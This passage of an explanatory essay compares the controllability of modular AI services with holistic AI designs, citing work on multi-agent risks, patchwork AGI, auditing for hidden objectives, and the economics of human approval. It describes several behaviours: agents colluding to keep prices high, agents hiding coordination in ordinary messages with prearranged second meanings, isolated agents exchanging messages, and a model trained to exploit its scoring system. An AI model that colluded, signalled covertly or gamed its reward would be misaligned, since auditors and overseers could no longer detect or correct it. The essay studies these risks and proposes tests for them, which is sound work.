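so they double about every three days. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93, plus shipping, before somebody intervened. These were about as bounded as services can be, and the interface between them was a public price that anyone could read. Drexler's restrictions on information and resources would not have prevented the result. On the other hand, an outsider could explain it from two numbers.

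*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and many colleagues published in February 2025, sorts such problems by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as when two cars that learned different rules for making way for an ambulance steer into each other. Agents with different goals can come into conflict. Agents can also collude, cooperating when people don't want them to, for instance by keeping prices high. Collusion is the most troublesome of these for a design in which services check each other. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent collusion between very capable systems, and conditions such as different training and limited communication could plausibly help, but someone has to enforce them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

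A readable interface doesn't guarantee that people will understand the messages. Two agents could give ordinary sentences a prearranged second meaning, so that an invoice marked "urgent" also meant "raise your price". An auditor could not detect this by reading the messages alone, and would have to notice that the agents' behaviour changed together.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this a "patchwork" AGI. One agent might search documents, another write code and a third manage payments. A company that tested each agent separately for dangers would not have tested what the group could do. The group resembles Drexler's collection of services, but the paper treats it as a source of danger.

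Tomašev and colleagues would keep the agents separate and have them trade services in controlled markets, with limits on contact with the outside economy, records that auditors can inspect, reputations that affect which agents get work, and human oversight. This follows Leveson's thesis better than a single large agent would, since she wants designers to constrain how components interact. But a market with thousands of agents is itself a complicated system, and its rules could also have unintended effects.

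### Where to inspect a tightly integrated machine

In the same study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson blames interactive complexity and *tight coupling*, meaning that what happens in one part quickly affects others. She says software lets people build systems whose interactions they can't fully plan, understand or guard against. She agrees with the holists that engineers should analyse the whole, but her diagnosis also counts against building machines in which everything affects everything else. Safety engineers often recommend removing unnecessary complexity and loosening the connections between parts, which makes a system more nearly decomposable.

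A transversal function is, almost by definition, tightly coupled to many tasks. If a robot's attention mechanism gives too little weight to quiet noises, cooking, cleaning and childcare all become more dangerous. Correcting the weight might also change how the robot does many jobs that were going well. A fault in a separate cooking module would be easier to contain, since the owner could switch that module off and keep the rest.

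Holists can reply that a shared mechanism also gives engineers one place to intervene. If a single scheduler allocates computing time to every process in a robot, an engineer can give the command "stop" the highest priority there, instead of relying on many teams to program it correctly. This is an advantage of a designed holistic architecture, but only if the scheduler stays separate enough for engineers to find and the robot's learning cannot change that priority.

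Networks trained end to end may have no such place. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside them, but their methods still explain only a small part of a large model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted one fault and told the teams that there was something to find, so the problem was easier than the one most overseers will face.

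### Does competition favour general agents?

If general agents are much more useful than bounded services, companies may build them even if they are harder to control. Drexler expects less pressure to build them than many people do. He argues that a single general agent has no compelling advantage over a full range of services, that human oversight is useful in itself, and that competition gives people little reason to hand their strategic decisions to machines. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He thought that systems able to choose their own actions would be more useful and would learn better, because they could decide what data to collect and how to use their computing time.

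A hypothetical job shows when each of them would be right. An agent can finish the job alone in one hour. If a person has to approve 12 steps and takes 15 minutes each time, the job takes four hours. Working without approval saves three hours per job, but suppose that one job in 100 then goes wrong and takes 500 hours to put right, or five hours per job on average. A company that has to do all the repair work itself should keep the approvals. If half of that work falls on other people, the company loses only 2.5 hours per job and does better without the approvals.

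Competition can reward oversight when companies pay for the harm they cause and customers can recognise safe products, but neither condition is certain. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without approval. This suggests that demand for autonomy is stronger than Drexler expected, but it doesn't show that customers want agents to choose their own long-term goals.

Tight budgets and schedules can also weaken a whole-system approach. NASA asked for Mars Polar Lander at about half the cost of its previous Mars lander, and JPL found that many key technical areas had only one person each. Leveson adds that managers cutting costs often start with system safety and system engineering, the staff whose job is to look at the whole. A hurried company could just as easily neglect the connections between its services, so a control method that works only when everybody has plenty of time is a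 poor choice for either programme.

### What a direct comparison would measure

None of this work compares how easy it is to control two equally capable machines, one built from separate parts and one built as a whole. The accident reports include no holistic machine for comparison. Ought compared the accuracy of more and less divided programs, and Anthropic added its filters to a model that had already learned to refuse some requests.

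A fair study would give both machines the same body, tools and jobs, and adjust them until they did ordinary work about equally well. Otherwise one machine might look safer only because it did less. Harm per finished job is the obvious measure, but researchers would need roughly 23,500 jobs from each machine to tell a harm rate of one job in 1,000 from a rate of two in 1,000 with reasonable confidence.

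They could learn more quickly by planting faults, as the auditing study did. Some faults should lie inside one function, and others should appear only when two functions interact, as with the iron. Independent inspectors would then look for the faults, and the researchers would record how many the inspectors found, how long it took, and how often they reported a fault that wasn't there. The researchers would then correct each fault and check whether the correction held in new situations and whether it damaged other skills. They should also test how often each machine stops safely when someone suddenly tells it to, and repeat all the tests after both machines have learned several new jobs.

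If the control claim is right, the holistic machine should handle interruptions and faults between functions better. Drexler's side would expect the divided machine to make faults easier to locate and repairs less likely to affect other parts. Both predictions could be right, and the choice would then depend on which failures do more damage where the machine works.
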